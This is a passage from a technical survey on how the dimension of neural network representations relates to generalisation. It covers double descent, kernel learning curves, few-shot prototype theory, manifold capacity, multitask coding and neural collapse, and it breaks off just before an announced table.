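In the running example with 100 examples, the error is 12.5 at $k=110$ and 4.0 at $k=200$, then climbs slowly towards 5, the error of always predicting zero. Noise adds less error as $k$ grows, but the minimum-norm readout spreads its weight over all $k$ directions and recovers less of the signal. The lowest error for $k > n$ is therefore 4.0, compared with 1.1 for the ten useful directions alone.

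The second descent reaches a lower error than the first when no small set of directions is enough. For example, when the same total variance of 4 is spread over 1,000 directions, added in arbitrary order, and there are 100 examples, a few features give an error above 5. The error peaks near $k=100$, as before, and is lowest, at 4.7, with all 1,000 features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu address this case, where features are plentiful but individually too weak to select. They contrast it with "prescient" models, which add the most useful features first.

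A ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the training loss, removes the peak. With the best penalty, the error for 100 examples falls from 11 to about 2.4 at $k=90$ and from 2.0 to about 1.7 at $k=50$, but it stays at 1.1 for $k=10$. Useless directions still raise the error because the penalty shrinks both useful and useless weights.

### The eigenspectrum and its alignment with the task

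Real representations have unequal eigenvalues. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan treated this case in *Spectrum dependent learning curves in kernel regression and wide neural networks* (2020). Kernel regression is linear regression on a large, possibly infinite, set of features. Their result also applies to a linear readout of a frozen layer, where $\lambda_i$ are the covariance eigenvalues and $v_i$ is the part of the target's variance that lies along the $i$-th principal component. The readout learns a share $s_i$ of the target along each component:

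$$s_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + c}, \qquad \text{error} \approx \frac{\text{noise variance} + \sum_i v_i (1-s_i)^2}{1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The numerator is again the noise plus the missed signal, and the denominator reflects the error that estimation adds. The constant $c$ is set so that the shares plus $r/c$ sum to $n$, where $r$ is the strength of the ridge penalty, so the shares cannot sum to more than the number of examples. With no penalty and $k<n$, $c$ is zero and every share is 1. If the eigenvalues are also equal, the formula reduces to the least-squares one, up to a small correction. High-variance directions account for most of the total share, so a target that lies along them can be learned from few examples, while one that lies along low-variance directions needs many. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) called the match between the target and the high-variance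 directions task–model alignment.

Take a representation with 1,000 directions, ten with a variance of 1 and the rest with a variance of 0.01. Its participation ratio is 39. With 100 examples, no penalty and the same target variance and noise as before, the error is 1.2 if the target lies along the ten large directions. If the target lies along ten of the small ones, the error is 5.2, slightly worse than always predicting zero. The representation is the same in both cases, so no measure of its dimension can account for the difference in error.

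In both cases the readout reproduces all 100 noisy training labels exactly. When the target lies along the large directions, this does almost no harm, because the fitted noise goes mostly into the 990 weak directions, each of which adds very little to the prediction for a new example. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting and Noisy Features* (2020) also uses noise in the features to explain double descent, with an upper bound on the error that follows a similar curve as features are added.

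A long tail of weak directions can be harmless or even useful, provided that the strong directions encode the information the task needs. The theory takes the representation as given, so it cannot explain how training shapes the eigenspectrum. According to a separate argument, smoothness limits how slowly the eigenspectrum can decay.

### Learning a new class from a few examples

In classification, the within-class dimension may be the one that matters. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, studied how a readout can learn a new class from a few images. They tested ResNet50, an image classifier trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes, on 1,000 classes that were not in its training data. For each pair of new classes, they averaged the activations of a few images per class to get a prototype of each class, then assigned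 each test image to the class with the nearer prototype. Accuracy was 98.6% with five images per class and 92.0% with one. The same procedure gave between 50% and 65% on raw pixels or on an untrained network, where guessing gives 50%.

Their theory approximates each class by an ellipsoid and predicts the error from a signal-to-noise ratio. For test images of class $a$ against class $b$, with $m$ examples of each, the main terms are

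$$\text{SNR}_a = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\|\Delta x_0\|^2 + (R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1)/m}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{m D_a} + \dfrac{\|\Delta x_0\cdot U_b\|^2}{m} + \|\Delta x_0\cdot U_a\|^2}}$$

The predicted error is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds this ratio. The formula contains four geometric quantities:

- **Signal**, $\|\Delta x_0\|^2$: the squared distance between the two class centres, in units of the squared radius $R_a^2$ of class $a$.
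- **Bias**, $R_b^2/R_a^2 - 1$: the difference in size between the classes. It makes errors more common for images of the larger class.
- **Dimension**, $D_a$: the participation ratio within class $a$.
- **Signal–noise overlap**, $\|\Delta x_0\cdot U_a\|^2$ and $\|\Delta x_0\cdot U_b\|^2$: how much each class varies along the line that joins the two centres.

Dimension matters because a prototype made from a few images is off-centre. Its error is the average deviation of those images from the true class centre, and the test image has its own deviation. The dot product of these two deviations disturbs the comparison of distances. The deviations often point the same way by chance when the class varies along only a few directions, but they are almost perpendicular when it varies independently along many, so the disturbance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{D_a}$.

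More examples bring the prototype closer to the true centre and make the effect of dimension fade. Take two similar classes of equal size, with a signal of 0.5 and both overlaps equal to 0.02. The formula predicts these error rates:

| Examples per class | Within-class dimension 10 | Within-class dimension 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 12% | 7% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 4.0% |

What remains with many examples is the overlap, which no amount of averaging removes.

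Predicted errors closely matched measured ones for pairs of new classes in ResNet50. Dimension is only one of four terms in the prediction, and the others can outweigh it. Sorscher and colleagues found that few-shot error in trained networks fell with depth, but for different reasons in different layers. In the early layers, within-class dimension grew greatly and signal–noise overlap fell, while the distance between class centres stayed roughly constant. In the last few layers, dimension shrank and overlap rose slightly, but error kept falling because the class centres moved sharply apart. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) reports that differences in accuracy across most network layers come from dimension, whereas differences across human visual cortex come from the distance between centres.

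Overlap may matter more than signal or dimension. According to *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026), prototype accuracy in vision, audio and language models depends on a sparse set of directions aligned with the class centres. Breaking this alignment while preserving the rest of the geometry removed nearly all errors. *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) extends the theory beyond object classes to networks that infer abstract rules from images, where more signal, more dimensions and less overlap again lower the error.

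### Separating many known classes at once

The theory of manifold capacity reaches the opposite conclusion about within-class dimension. It asks how many classes a layer can hold if a hyperplane must be able to split them into two arbitrary groups, with every point of a class on the same side. This is Cover's question with whole classes in place of points. If each class were a single point, the limit would be two classes per unit. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give the number of classes per unit for classes that extend in many directions:

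$$\alpha_C = \frac{1 + R_M^{-2}}{D_M}$$

Here $R_M$ is the radius of a class relative to the distance between class centres, and $D_M$ is the class's dimension. In a layer of 2,048 units with $R_M = 1$, the limit is about 410 classes when each has dimension 10 and about 102 when each has dimension 40.

If a class extends far in $D$ directions, a hyperplane can keep all of it on one side only by running almost parallel to each of these directions. Each such class therefore uses up about $D$ of the hyperplane's degrees of freedom. The radius term corrects for smaller classes, which the hyperplane can avoid cutting through without running parallel to these directions.

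Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency (GLUE) is a more general version. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, use it for measured activations. They define $N_{\text{crit}}$ as the smallest number of dimensions to which one can randomly project the layer and still have at least an even chance that a hyperplane separates the classes. With $P$ classes,

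$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\, D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}$$

A smaller $N_{\text{crit}}$ means the classes are easier to separate, so low dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ and small radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ both help. The third quantity, the utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$, lies between 0 and 1. When it equals 1, the formula reduces to Li and colleagues' formula.

GLUE measures dimension and radius on *anchor points*. For each random direction, these are the points, one per class, that matter most for separation in that direction, and they may lie between data points. They act as support vectors, the few points that fix the position of a separating hyperplane. $D_{\text{eff}}$ can therefore differ, on the same data, from the within-class participation ratio, which weights all the points of a class equally.

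Capacity does not measure test accuracy. As a proxy, Li and colleagues use the margin, the distance between the hyperplane and the nearest anchor points. A layer with $\alpha$ classes per unit has a margin of

$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{1+R_M^2}{\alpha}} - R_M\sqrt{D_M}$$

when $\alpha$ is below capacity. For given $\alpha$ and $R_M$, a lower dimension gives a wider margin. Across the layers of a trained ResNet the margin grew about sevenfold from the pixels to the last hidden layer, while the dimension and radius of the classes fell.

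Both theories can hold because they describe different tasks. Capacity concerns many classes and a hyperplane chosen with full knowledge of every class, so each direction of variation makes the classes harder to separate. In the few-shot setting, a few examples from two classes determine the hyperplane, and spreading the same variation over more directions makes the class averages more useful. In the example above, reducing the dimensionality from 40 to 10 quadruples the layer's capacity but raises the one-shot error from 16% to 25%. Compression towards neural collapse can therefore help the trained task but make new classes harder to learn. Chou and colleagues used the GLUE measures to forecast transfer to new classes.

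### Many tasks that share the same underlying variables

A representation often has to serve many tasks that depend on the same underlying variables, such as the position, size and angle of an object. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2024) derives the average error over such a family of tasks. The model has $d$ latent variables, which the readout never observes directly. Each task is to classify inputs by which side of a random flat boundary in the latent space they lie on. The readout learns from $p$ labelled examples by a Hebbian rule, which sets its weights to the average of the activation vectors, each multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$. If the two labels are equally common, this amounts to comparing two prototypes.

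When activations and latent variables are jointly Gaussian, and under conditions on their eigenspectra, the average error is

$$E = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2p\,c^2\,PR} + \frac{1}{f} + \frac{1}{s} - 1}$$

The error falls as any of four quantities rises while the others stay fixed:

- **Neural–latent correlation** $c$: how strongly the activations vary with the latent variables overall.
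- **Dimension** $PR$: the participation ratio of all activations, not of one class.
- **Signal–signal factorisation** $f$: how close the layer comes to representing different latent variables along perpendicular directions with equal variance.
- **Signal–noise factorisation** $s$: how little unrelated variation falls along the directions that represent the latent variables.

The number of examples divides only the term with $c$ and $PR$. More data can therefore overcome low correlation or low dimension, but it cannot remove the error caused by poor factorisation.

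The formula seems to favour high dimension, especially when examples are few. But a layer cannot raise one quantity without affecting the others. Wakhloo and colleagues searched for the covariances that minimise the error among all those that could exist, given the latent variables and $p$. In the best code, each independent latent variable has its own perpendicular direction. If $\omega_i$ is the variance of a latent variable, the best variance for its direction is

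$$\psi_i \propto \frac{\omega_i}{2p\,\omega_i + \pi\sum_k \omega_k}$$

In this model, a latent variable with little variance carries little information about the labels on average, because the random boundaries depend mostly on the variables that vary a lot. When $p$ is small, the second term of the denominator dominates, $\psi_i$ is nearly proportional to $\omega_i$, and the low-variance variables stay compressed. When $p$ is large, the first term dominates and all directions receive almost equal variance.

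Take 100 latent variables, of which 50 have a variance of 1 and 50 have a variance of 0.1. The formula then gives:

| Training examples $p$ | Variance of a strong direction relative to a weak one | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 61 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 94 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 100 |

With few examples, the readout cannot estimate how much each weak variable matters to the task, and giving these variables more variance mainly adds noise to its weights. With many examples, it can learn their effect, and compressing them would lose information. The optimal representation therefore has a lower dimension when data are scarce, which looks like the reverse of the few-shot result. Wakhloo and colleagues explain that the contribution of dimension to the error shrinks as $1/p$ in both theories, but in theirs it trades off against the factorisation terms and the requirement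 of a valid covariance matrix. The two theories also define "dimension" differently. Sorscher and colleagues measure the spread within one class, and most of that spread is irrelevant to telling classes apart.

The Gaussian assumption was not essential. Wakhloo and colleagues passed 40 Gaussian latent variables through a random network, and trained a second network with four hidden layers to solve 500 tasks from the first network's output. They then tested the Hebbian readout on new tasks at each layer, and their formula closely matched the measured error. During training, both factorisation terms and the dimension rose in all layers, with dimension rising most after each nonlinearity (the step that sets negative activations to zero). The best code changes in a similar way as the number of examples grows. Within the trained network, however, each nonlinearity raised the dimension and each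 linear step lowered it, while the error barely changed, so a rise in dimension from one step to the next was not evidence of improvement.

The work later appeared in *Nature Neuroscience*. *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations* (John, 2026), a summary of that version, reports that recordings from rats during learning show the same shift from compressed to expanded codes. The theory still describes only one simple learning rule. Based on the least-squares theories, Wakhloo and colleagues suspect that the trend also holds for other readouts and for regression, but they leave this to future work.

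### Bounds based on intrinsic dimension

The results so far concern linear dimension. Theorems about intrinsic dimension mostly give the rate at which the error shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows. An early example is *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Nakada and Imaizumi, 2019). It proved that a suitably sized deep network, fitted by least squares to noisy values of a function with smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), reaches an error of order $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the inputs, not the number of pixels. The paper also proved that no method can do better in the worst case.

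The rate is very sensitive to $d$. For $\beta = 1$, halving the error takes $2^{1+d/2}$ times as many examples. Nakada and Imaizumi list estimates of the intrinsic dimension of MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, that range from 13 to 37 depending on the estimator. The factor is about 180 for $d = 13$ and about 740,000 for $d = 37$, so the theorem gives no usable prediction without a reliable estimate of $d$. The theorem also concerns the dimension of the data, which training cannot change.

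Perera, Alves dos Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Gap*, obtained an exact asymptotic law in place of a bound. They define the representation gap as the average squared distance from a true data point to the nearest point that a trained model can generate. For large $n$ it behaves like

$$\text{gap} \sim \frac{J}{n^{2/d}}$$

where $J$ depends on the geometry of the data and $d$ is its intrinsic dimension minus any dimensions that the model's built-in symmetries cover. For points on the surface of a sphere, $d$ is 2 for an ordinary model and 1 for a model with rotational symmetry about an axis. Ten times as much data then cuts the gap tenfold or a hundredfold.

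The law assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface. It also assumes a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into data step by step) that minimises its training loss exactly under its symmetry constraint. Such a model generates only its training examples and their symmetric copies, so the law describes how quickly training examples fill the space. Perera and colleagues extend the law to supervised prediction, with bounds that relate the gap to the generalisation error. As in Nakada and Imaizumi's theorem, $d$ is not the dimension of a hidden layer.

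A bound that does involve hidden layers comes from Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*. For a trained network and a layer $k$ with intrinsic dimension $d_k$, they prove that with high probability

$$\text{true loss} \le \text{loss on } n \text{ examples} + \bar L_k\left(C_k\, n^{-1/(d_k+\epsilon)} + \text{a term of order } n^{-1/2}\right) + \text{label term}$$

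The factor $\bar L_k$ combines two Lipschitz constants, one for the rest of the network after layer $k$ and one for the best predictor from that layer. The label term accounts for the label information missing from the layer. The proof starts from the Wasserstein distance between the empirical distribution of the $n$ representations and the full distribution, which is the least work needed to reshape one into the other. This distance shrinks faster with $n$ in low dimensions, where $n$ points cover a distribution well. The Lipschitz constants then limit how much the remaining mismatch can change the loss. The theorem assumes bounded representations, a smooth loss, a Lipschitz best predictor and a large enough $n$.

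The bound is weaker evidence for low dimension than it looks. It assumes that the network is fixed and the examples are independent of it. Under those assumptions, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, already limits the difference between the two losses to order $n^{-1/2}$, whatever the dimension. The dimension term therefore comes from the proof technique and is unnecessary for a fixed network. In their experiments, Yu, Ouyang and colleagues compare the test loss with the training loss, which the theorem does not cover because the training set is not independent of the network.

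Network A can have a lower upper bound on its error than network B and still have a higher error, because B's error may be far below its bound. The other terms in the bound also change with the dimension. For example, a layer that maps every input to the same point has an intrinsic dimension of zero, which minimises the dimension term, but its output contains no information about the labels.

Yu, Ouyang and colleagues trained six-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, reducing the width of the third layer from 100 units to 10 across networks. As the layer narrowed, the intrinsic dimension of its representation fell steadily, but their estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant rose, particularly at the smallest widths. The gap between training and test loss did not shrink consistently.

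## Experiments that vary the task

Theories of linear readouts take the representation as given. To find out what determines its dimension, researchers train networks on tasks they control, for example by choosing the number of classes or the dimension of the inputs. When two networks differ only in their task, the task must have caused any consistent difference between their representations. But most of these networks have a few hundred units per layer and learn synthetic data, so the experiments can identify a cause without showing how strong its effect is in a large model.

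### Expansion in early layers, compression in later ones

In *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues trained a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories) and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. At each layer they estimated the intrinsic dimension of every class separately and averaged the results. They used two estimators, a local one based on nearest-neighbour distances and a global one. The global estimator links each point to its 20 nearest neighbours, measures the distance between any two points along these links, and finds the dimension of the sphere whose distribution of distances is most similar.

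Both estimates rose across the early layers and fell across the later ones. They were on the order of ten, in layers with thousands of units. The ReLU steps, which set negative activations to zero, raised the estimates by a factor of 1.16 on average, and the weight matrices produced most of the compression.

Part of this profile comes from the architecture. Before training, convolutional layers tended to raise the local dimension and fully connected layers tended to lower it. Training raised the local dimension slightly in the early layers and lowered it considerably in the last ones. In the ResNet, however, training raised the global estimate in every layer, so whether it compressed the last layers depends on the scale of the measurement. By Schulte and Rügamer's theorem, intrinsic dimension cannot truly rise from one layer to the next, so the early expansion must be an effect of measuring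 at a finite scale. The theorem does allow a trained and an untrained network to differ at the same layer.

Doubling the number of units in each layer raised the accuracy of the Fashion-MNIST network by 2.1% but barely changed the within-class dimension. Training the ResNet on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, did not raise the dimension significantly either. Recanatesi and colleagues suggest that training finds the lowest-dimensional representation that solves the task, and that this helps networks generalise. They did not compare the accuracy of networks with different dimensions to test whether a lower dimension helps generalisation.

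### How noise in training could compress a representation

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, computes each weight update from a small random batch of examples, so the updates are noisy. Recanatesi and colleagues modelled this noise by adding a random term $\sigma\xi$ to the output weights, where $\xi$ is Gaussian with variance 1 and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. For one output with weights $w$, hidden activations $h$ and target $y$, the squared error averaged over the noise is

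$$\left\langle \left(y - (w + \sigma\xi)\cdot h\right)^2 \right\rangle = (y - w\cdot h)^2 + \sigma^2 \|h\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary error, and the second penalises large activations. Activity in a direction that doesn't affect the output adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so the best solution has none. For example, with two hidden units, output weights $(1, 0)$, a target of 1 and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the best activations are 0.99 for the first unit and 0 for the second. If there were no noise, the second unit could take any value without changing the error.

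If the activations can take any value, a network with ten outputs keeps at most ten dimensions in its last hidden layer. ReLU units cannot have negative activations, so the layer must keep some activity that the readout ignores. A task that is not linearly separable also needs extra dimensions, and solving it incurs a larger penalty. Recanatesi and colleagues argue that the balance between the task loss and the penalty makes networks expand their representations where the task requires it and compress them elsewhere.

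The penalty acts on the size of the activations and affects their dimension only indirectly. If all activations shrank by the same factor while the output weights grew to compensate, the penalty would fall and the participation ratio would stay the same. Real gradient noise is also correlated and changes during training. In the doctoral thesis *Revealing structure in trained neural networks through dimensionality-based methods*, Farrell (2020) analysed the actual noise of two training steps in a linear network with one hidden layer. Under restrictive assumptions, the noise shrinks activity in directions that do not affect the readout, by an amount proportional to the cube of the learning rate and to the squared error. The effect of one step is tiny, and a network that learns the task quickly may compress less.

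Experiments support noise as one cause of compression, but not as the only one. In a seven-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, Recanatesi and colleagues found stronger compression when they injected noise into the weights or used smaller batches. Farrell compared training on one example at a time with training on the full dataset at every step. Single-example training usually led to a low participation ratio in the last hidden layer, while full-batch training often did not, even though its loss was lower throughout. But networks with tanh units (whose activations level off at −1 and 1) and a cross-entropy loss compressed in both cases. Networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent did not compress significantly. Compression required optimisers such as RMSprop and Adam, which the theory does not cover and which scale each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients.

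### Input dimension and starting dynamics

*Gradient-based learning drives robust representations in recurrent neural networks* (Farrell, Recanatesi and colleagues, 2022) studies compression and expansion in recurrent networks, where time steps play the role of layers. Each input is a point from one of 60 Gaussian clusters, and each cluster is randomly assigned one of two labels. A network of 200 units receives the input for one time step and then runs for nine steps without input, after which a linear readout classifies its state.

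Farrell used cluster centres that either filled all 200 dimensions or lay in a plane, and random starting connections that were either moderate or very strong. Very strong connections make the network chaotic, meaning that small differences between two states grow over time, while moderate ones put it close to the threshold of chaos.

| Inputs | Start near the threshold of chaos | Strongly chaotic start |
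|---|---|---|
| 200 dimensions | Compresses; perfect test accuracy | Compresses; perfect test accuracy |
| 2 dimensions, sent to all units | Expands a little; lower accuracy | Expands until about step 7, then compresses; near-perfect accuracy |
| 2 dimensions, sent to two units | Hardly expands; median accuracy about 75% | Expands without a clear compression phase; near-perfect accuracy |

The 200-dimensional clusters are linearly separable from the start, so the network does not need to expand them, but it still compresses them. A straight line generally cannot separate 60 randomly labelled clusters in a plane, so the network must first expand the representation. The strongly chaotic network did this even before training, and training added compression just before the readout. The network near the threshold of chaos started without this expansion, and gradient descent did not create enough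 of it.

The profile depended on the learning rate as well as the task. When planar inputs were sent to all units, doubling the learning rate could strongly inhibit the expansion, and halving it made the later compression much weaker. Feedforward networks with ten hidden layers, trained on the same kind of planar clusters, also usually expanded and then compressed their representations, but the position and height of the peak varied with the training settings.

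Farrell also tested whether the compressed representations generalise, by training a linear classifier on the network's responses to 80% of the clusters and testing it on the other 20%. The classifier did poorly on untrained networks and perfectly on networks trained with 200-dimensional inputs. This is a weaker test than it looks because the labels are random, so the classifier could reliably label held-out clusters only if the network had already been trained on them. The result shows that the network grouped clusters consistently by label, but not how it would treat new clusters or classes.

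Compression reduced flexibility when the task changed. Farrell replaced the data with new clusters and new labels after ten epochs (passes through the training data), and the strongly chaotic network recovered perfect accuracy sooner. The proposed explanation is that the other network had packed the points of each class so tightly that they were hard to separate again. *The Effect of Representational Compression on Flexibility Across Learning* reports a similar effect in people and artificial networks, which first practised one rule and then had to switch to a rule about a different feature. Longer practice made both groups less flexible. Networks that also had to reconstruct their inputs kept a higher dimension and lost less flexibility.

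### The number of classes

In Farrell's recurrent networks, the participation ratio at the readout rose with the number of class labels but stayed small and flat as the number of clusters grew. One would expect this if training gathers all the clusters with the same label into one compact group. On MNIST, the participation ratio fell to roughly ten, which is the number of digits and close to the nine that ten equally spaced class centres would give.

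This effect was much weaker in a larger network. Farrell trained VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On both, the participation ratio rose in the early layers and fell in the last ones, but it was not significantly higher with 100 classes than with 10. Part of the difference may be because classes of natural images share features, whereas the synthetic labels were random. A cause found in a 200-unit network may not have an effect of similar size in a standard image classifier.

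### Several tasks on the same variables

A network can also learn several tasks on the same inputs at once. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) generated each input from five latent variables. They first passed these variables through a network trained to make their representation as high-dimensional as possible without losing information, which raised the participation ratio from 5 to about 190. A second network received this representation and learned $P$ yes-or-no tasks. Each task was to decide which side of a random flat boundary in the latent space the input lay on.

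The last hidden layer adapted to the number of tasks. With one task it collapsed onto a single dimension, and with two tasks a two-dimensional structure dominated. With ten, it recovered the layout of the latent variables. Johnston and Fusi explain this with a simplified network that has a linear output layer and a squared-error loss. The loss is lowest when the hidden layer is a linear transformation of the vector of correct answers, so training strengthens a part of the representation with the same dimension as those answers. For $D$ latent variables this dimension is approximately

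$$\min(P, D)$$

Once there are more tasks than latent variables, a further task mostly repeats information that the layer already holds.

The rule gives the number of strong directions, and the participation ratio can be larger than that. For a very large number of random tasks on five latent variables, five directions account for about 70% of the variance of the correct answers. The rest is spread thinly over many more directions, which raises the participation ratio to about 10.

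To test generalisation, Johnston and Fusi trained a linear classifier on a new task using only inputs from one half of the latent space, then tested it on the other half. Accuracy exceeded 90% once the network had learned eight tasks. In a harder test, a linear regression had to predict the value of a latent variable in the unseen half, and it explained over 80% of the variance once the network had learned nine tasks. When each task applied only to part of the latent space, both tests required 14 tasks. After learning ten tasks, the network also needed few examples to learn a new one, and did nearly as well as a classifier that worked directly on the latent variables.

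Overlap between tasks mattered as much as their number. In a second experiment, Johnston and Fusi used tasks that divide the latent space into a grid and assign each cell at random to one of two categories. The answers to two such tasks are almost uncorrelated, so $P$ tasks need roughly $P$ dimensions, however few latent variables there are. Networks trained only on grid tasks did not recover the latent variables and extrapolated poorly. Adding more than 45 grid tasks to 15 of the original ones did only moderate harm, because the network kept the shared structure and added a smaller component for the grid tasks.

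These results fit both sides of the debate about dimension. The network trained on ten tasks has a much lower dimension than its input, but a higher one than the network trained on one task. It generalises better than both, since the input code hides the latent variables and the single-task network discards most of them. Low or high dimension helped here only to the extent that it matched the number of variables the tasks shared.

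Recurrent networks behave similarly. In *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024), a network trained on many tasks about a two-dimensional space organised its activity on a two-dimensional surface. A linear decoder recovered the latent variables almost as well outside the range of its training data (median $r^2$ of 0.96) as inside it (0.97), and the gap shrank as the number of tasks grew. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) found that models trained on several tasks develop more similar representations than models trained on one, even when the models have no task in common. That study did not measure dimension, but it too suggests that varied tasks lead networks to represent the variables that the tasks share.

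### A network with a bottleneck

Rajpal and Goodman (2026), in *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that a network must learn a low-dimensional representation to generalise to new kinds of data. Their task is to predict the next step of a ten-dimensional time series. Each series comes from a system with three variables, which a random rotation places in ten dimensions, with some added noise. The training data came from three systems, including the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system. The tests used three systems absent from training, as well as new rotations of the training systems.

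The input feeds 500 recurrent units with fixed random connections. A linear bottleneck layer compresses their activity, and a linear readout makes the prediction. Gradient descent trains the bottleneck, and ridge regression fits the readout. A version without the bottleneck fitted the training data but failed on both tests, and Rajpal and Goodman conclude that the bottleneck is necessary.

Error on both tests fell as the bottleneck grew wider, reached a minimum at ten units, and then rose slightly. At that width, the activity in the bottleneck still occupied only about three dimensions, the number of variables in the underlying system. But a ten-unit linear layer does not constrain a network with ten outputs, because any linear map from 500 units to ten outputs already has a rank of at most ten. The layer's narrowness therefore cannot explain why the ten-unit version did better than the version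 with no bottleneck. A more likely explanation is that gradient descent trained this layer, whereas the version without it had only fixed recurrent units and a fitted readout. The experiment is good evidence that a learned three-dimensional code helps on this task. Rajpal and Goodman leave open whether a network could generalise equally well without a compressed representation.

They also followed the representation during training with a measure called causal emergence:

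$$\Psi = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{i} I(Y^i_t; V_{t+1})$$

Here $V_t$ contains the first three principal components of the bottleneck at time $t$, $Y^i_t$ is the activation of the $i$-th recurrent unit, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. $\Psi$ is high when the three components together predict their own future well but single units predict it poorly.

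During training, $\Psi$ fell and then rose to its maximum, while the prediction error fell steadily. Rajpal and Goodman interpret the turning point as a switch from memorising to generalising. They compare it to grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. By definition, $V_t$ has three dimensions at every stage, so the curve does not show a fall and rise in dimension.

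Rajpal and Goodman made prediction harder by sampling each series more sparsely, so that consecutive points had less in common. This raised both the final value of $\Psi$ and the prediction error, so a higher $\Psi$ does not mean a lower error when tasks differ in difficulty. Across all models, the correlation between errors on the two generalisation tests (new rotations and new systems) fell from 0.34 to 0.03 after controlling for difficulty.

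### A task with a known hierarchy

The random hierarchy model of Cagnetta and colleagues, in which measured dimension falls at every layer, specifies exactly what a network should discard. Each class can produce any of $m$ short strings of high-level features, each of these features can produce any of $m$ strings of lower-level features, and so on for $L$ levels. The $m$ strings that stand for the same feature are synonyms, and swapping one for another never changes the class.

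A task with three levels, eight classes, eight features per level, eight synonyms and strings of length two has about 16.8 million possible inputs. Deep networks learned such tasks from close to $n_c m^L$ examples, where $n_c$ is the number of classes, $m$ the number of synonyms and $L$ the number of levels. That is about 4,100 examples here. Two-layer networks needed a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs.

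To see how the deep networks did this, Cagnetta and colleagues swapped synonyms in the input and measured how far the representation moved, relative to the typical distance between two inputs. After training, swaps at the lowest level had almost no effect from the second layer on, swaps at the next level had none from the third layer on, and so on. Each layer thus merges one level of synonyms, so the next layer receives fewer distinct patterns and the dimension falls steadily with depth. The synonyms merged at the same training-set size at which test error fell, so compression and generalisation appeared together. However, the model is designed to favour compression, since all variation within a class is irrelevant. The study also does not test the networks on new classes.

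In another version of the task, Cagnetta and colleagues kept the hierarchy but chose the rules so that every low-level pattern was equally common in all classes. Deep networks then performed close to chance, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, because they need correlations between low-level patterns and classes to discover which patterns are synonyms. The way a network is trained also matters. Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks*, describe lazy training as solving a task mainly by changing the readout weights. When trained this way, a convolutional network whose layers matched the hierarchy still made errors after training on nearly all the inputs.

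## Experiments that vary the architecture and the training

Networks that learn the same task can have representations of very different dimension. The loss function, the network's depth, the penalty on large weights and the size of the starting weights all affect the dimension, whether or not this improves generalisation. A correlation between dimension and accuracy can therefore come from a training setting that changes both.

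### Neural collapse

Researchers usually keep training a classifier after it has stopped making errors on its training images, because the loss can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured this stage in three architectures on seven datasets. They found a common pattern in the last hidden layer, which they named neural collapse:

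- The activations for all training images of a class converge to the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally spaced.
- The readout's weight vector for each class lines up with that class's mean.
- The network ends up assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean.

These properties fix the linear dimension of the layer. Let $m_1, \dots, m_C$ be the centred means of $C$ classes, scaled to length 1, and let $c$ be the cosine between any two of them. Centred means sum to zero, so

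$$0 = \Big\|\sum_i m_i\Big\|^2 = C + C(C-1)\,c, \qquad c = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

The matrix of dot products between the means has 1 on the diagonal and $c$ everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are $1-c = C/(C-1)$, which occurs $C-1$ times, and $1+(C-1)c = 0$, which occurs once. Up to a constant factor, its nonzero eigenvalues are also the nonzero covariance eigenvalues of the collapsed layer. The activations therefore vary equally in $C-1$ directions, and their rank and participation ratio both equal $C-1$. In any layer with at least $C-1$ units, both measures are 9 for ten classes and 999 for 1,000 classes.

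Networks approach this state gradually. Suppose there are ten classes, and the variation within them spreads evenly over 50 directions perpendicular to the class means. The table shows the participation ratio as this variation shrinks.

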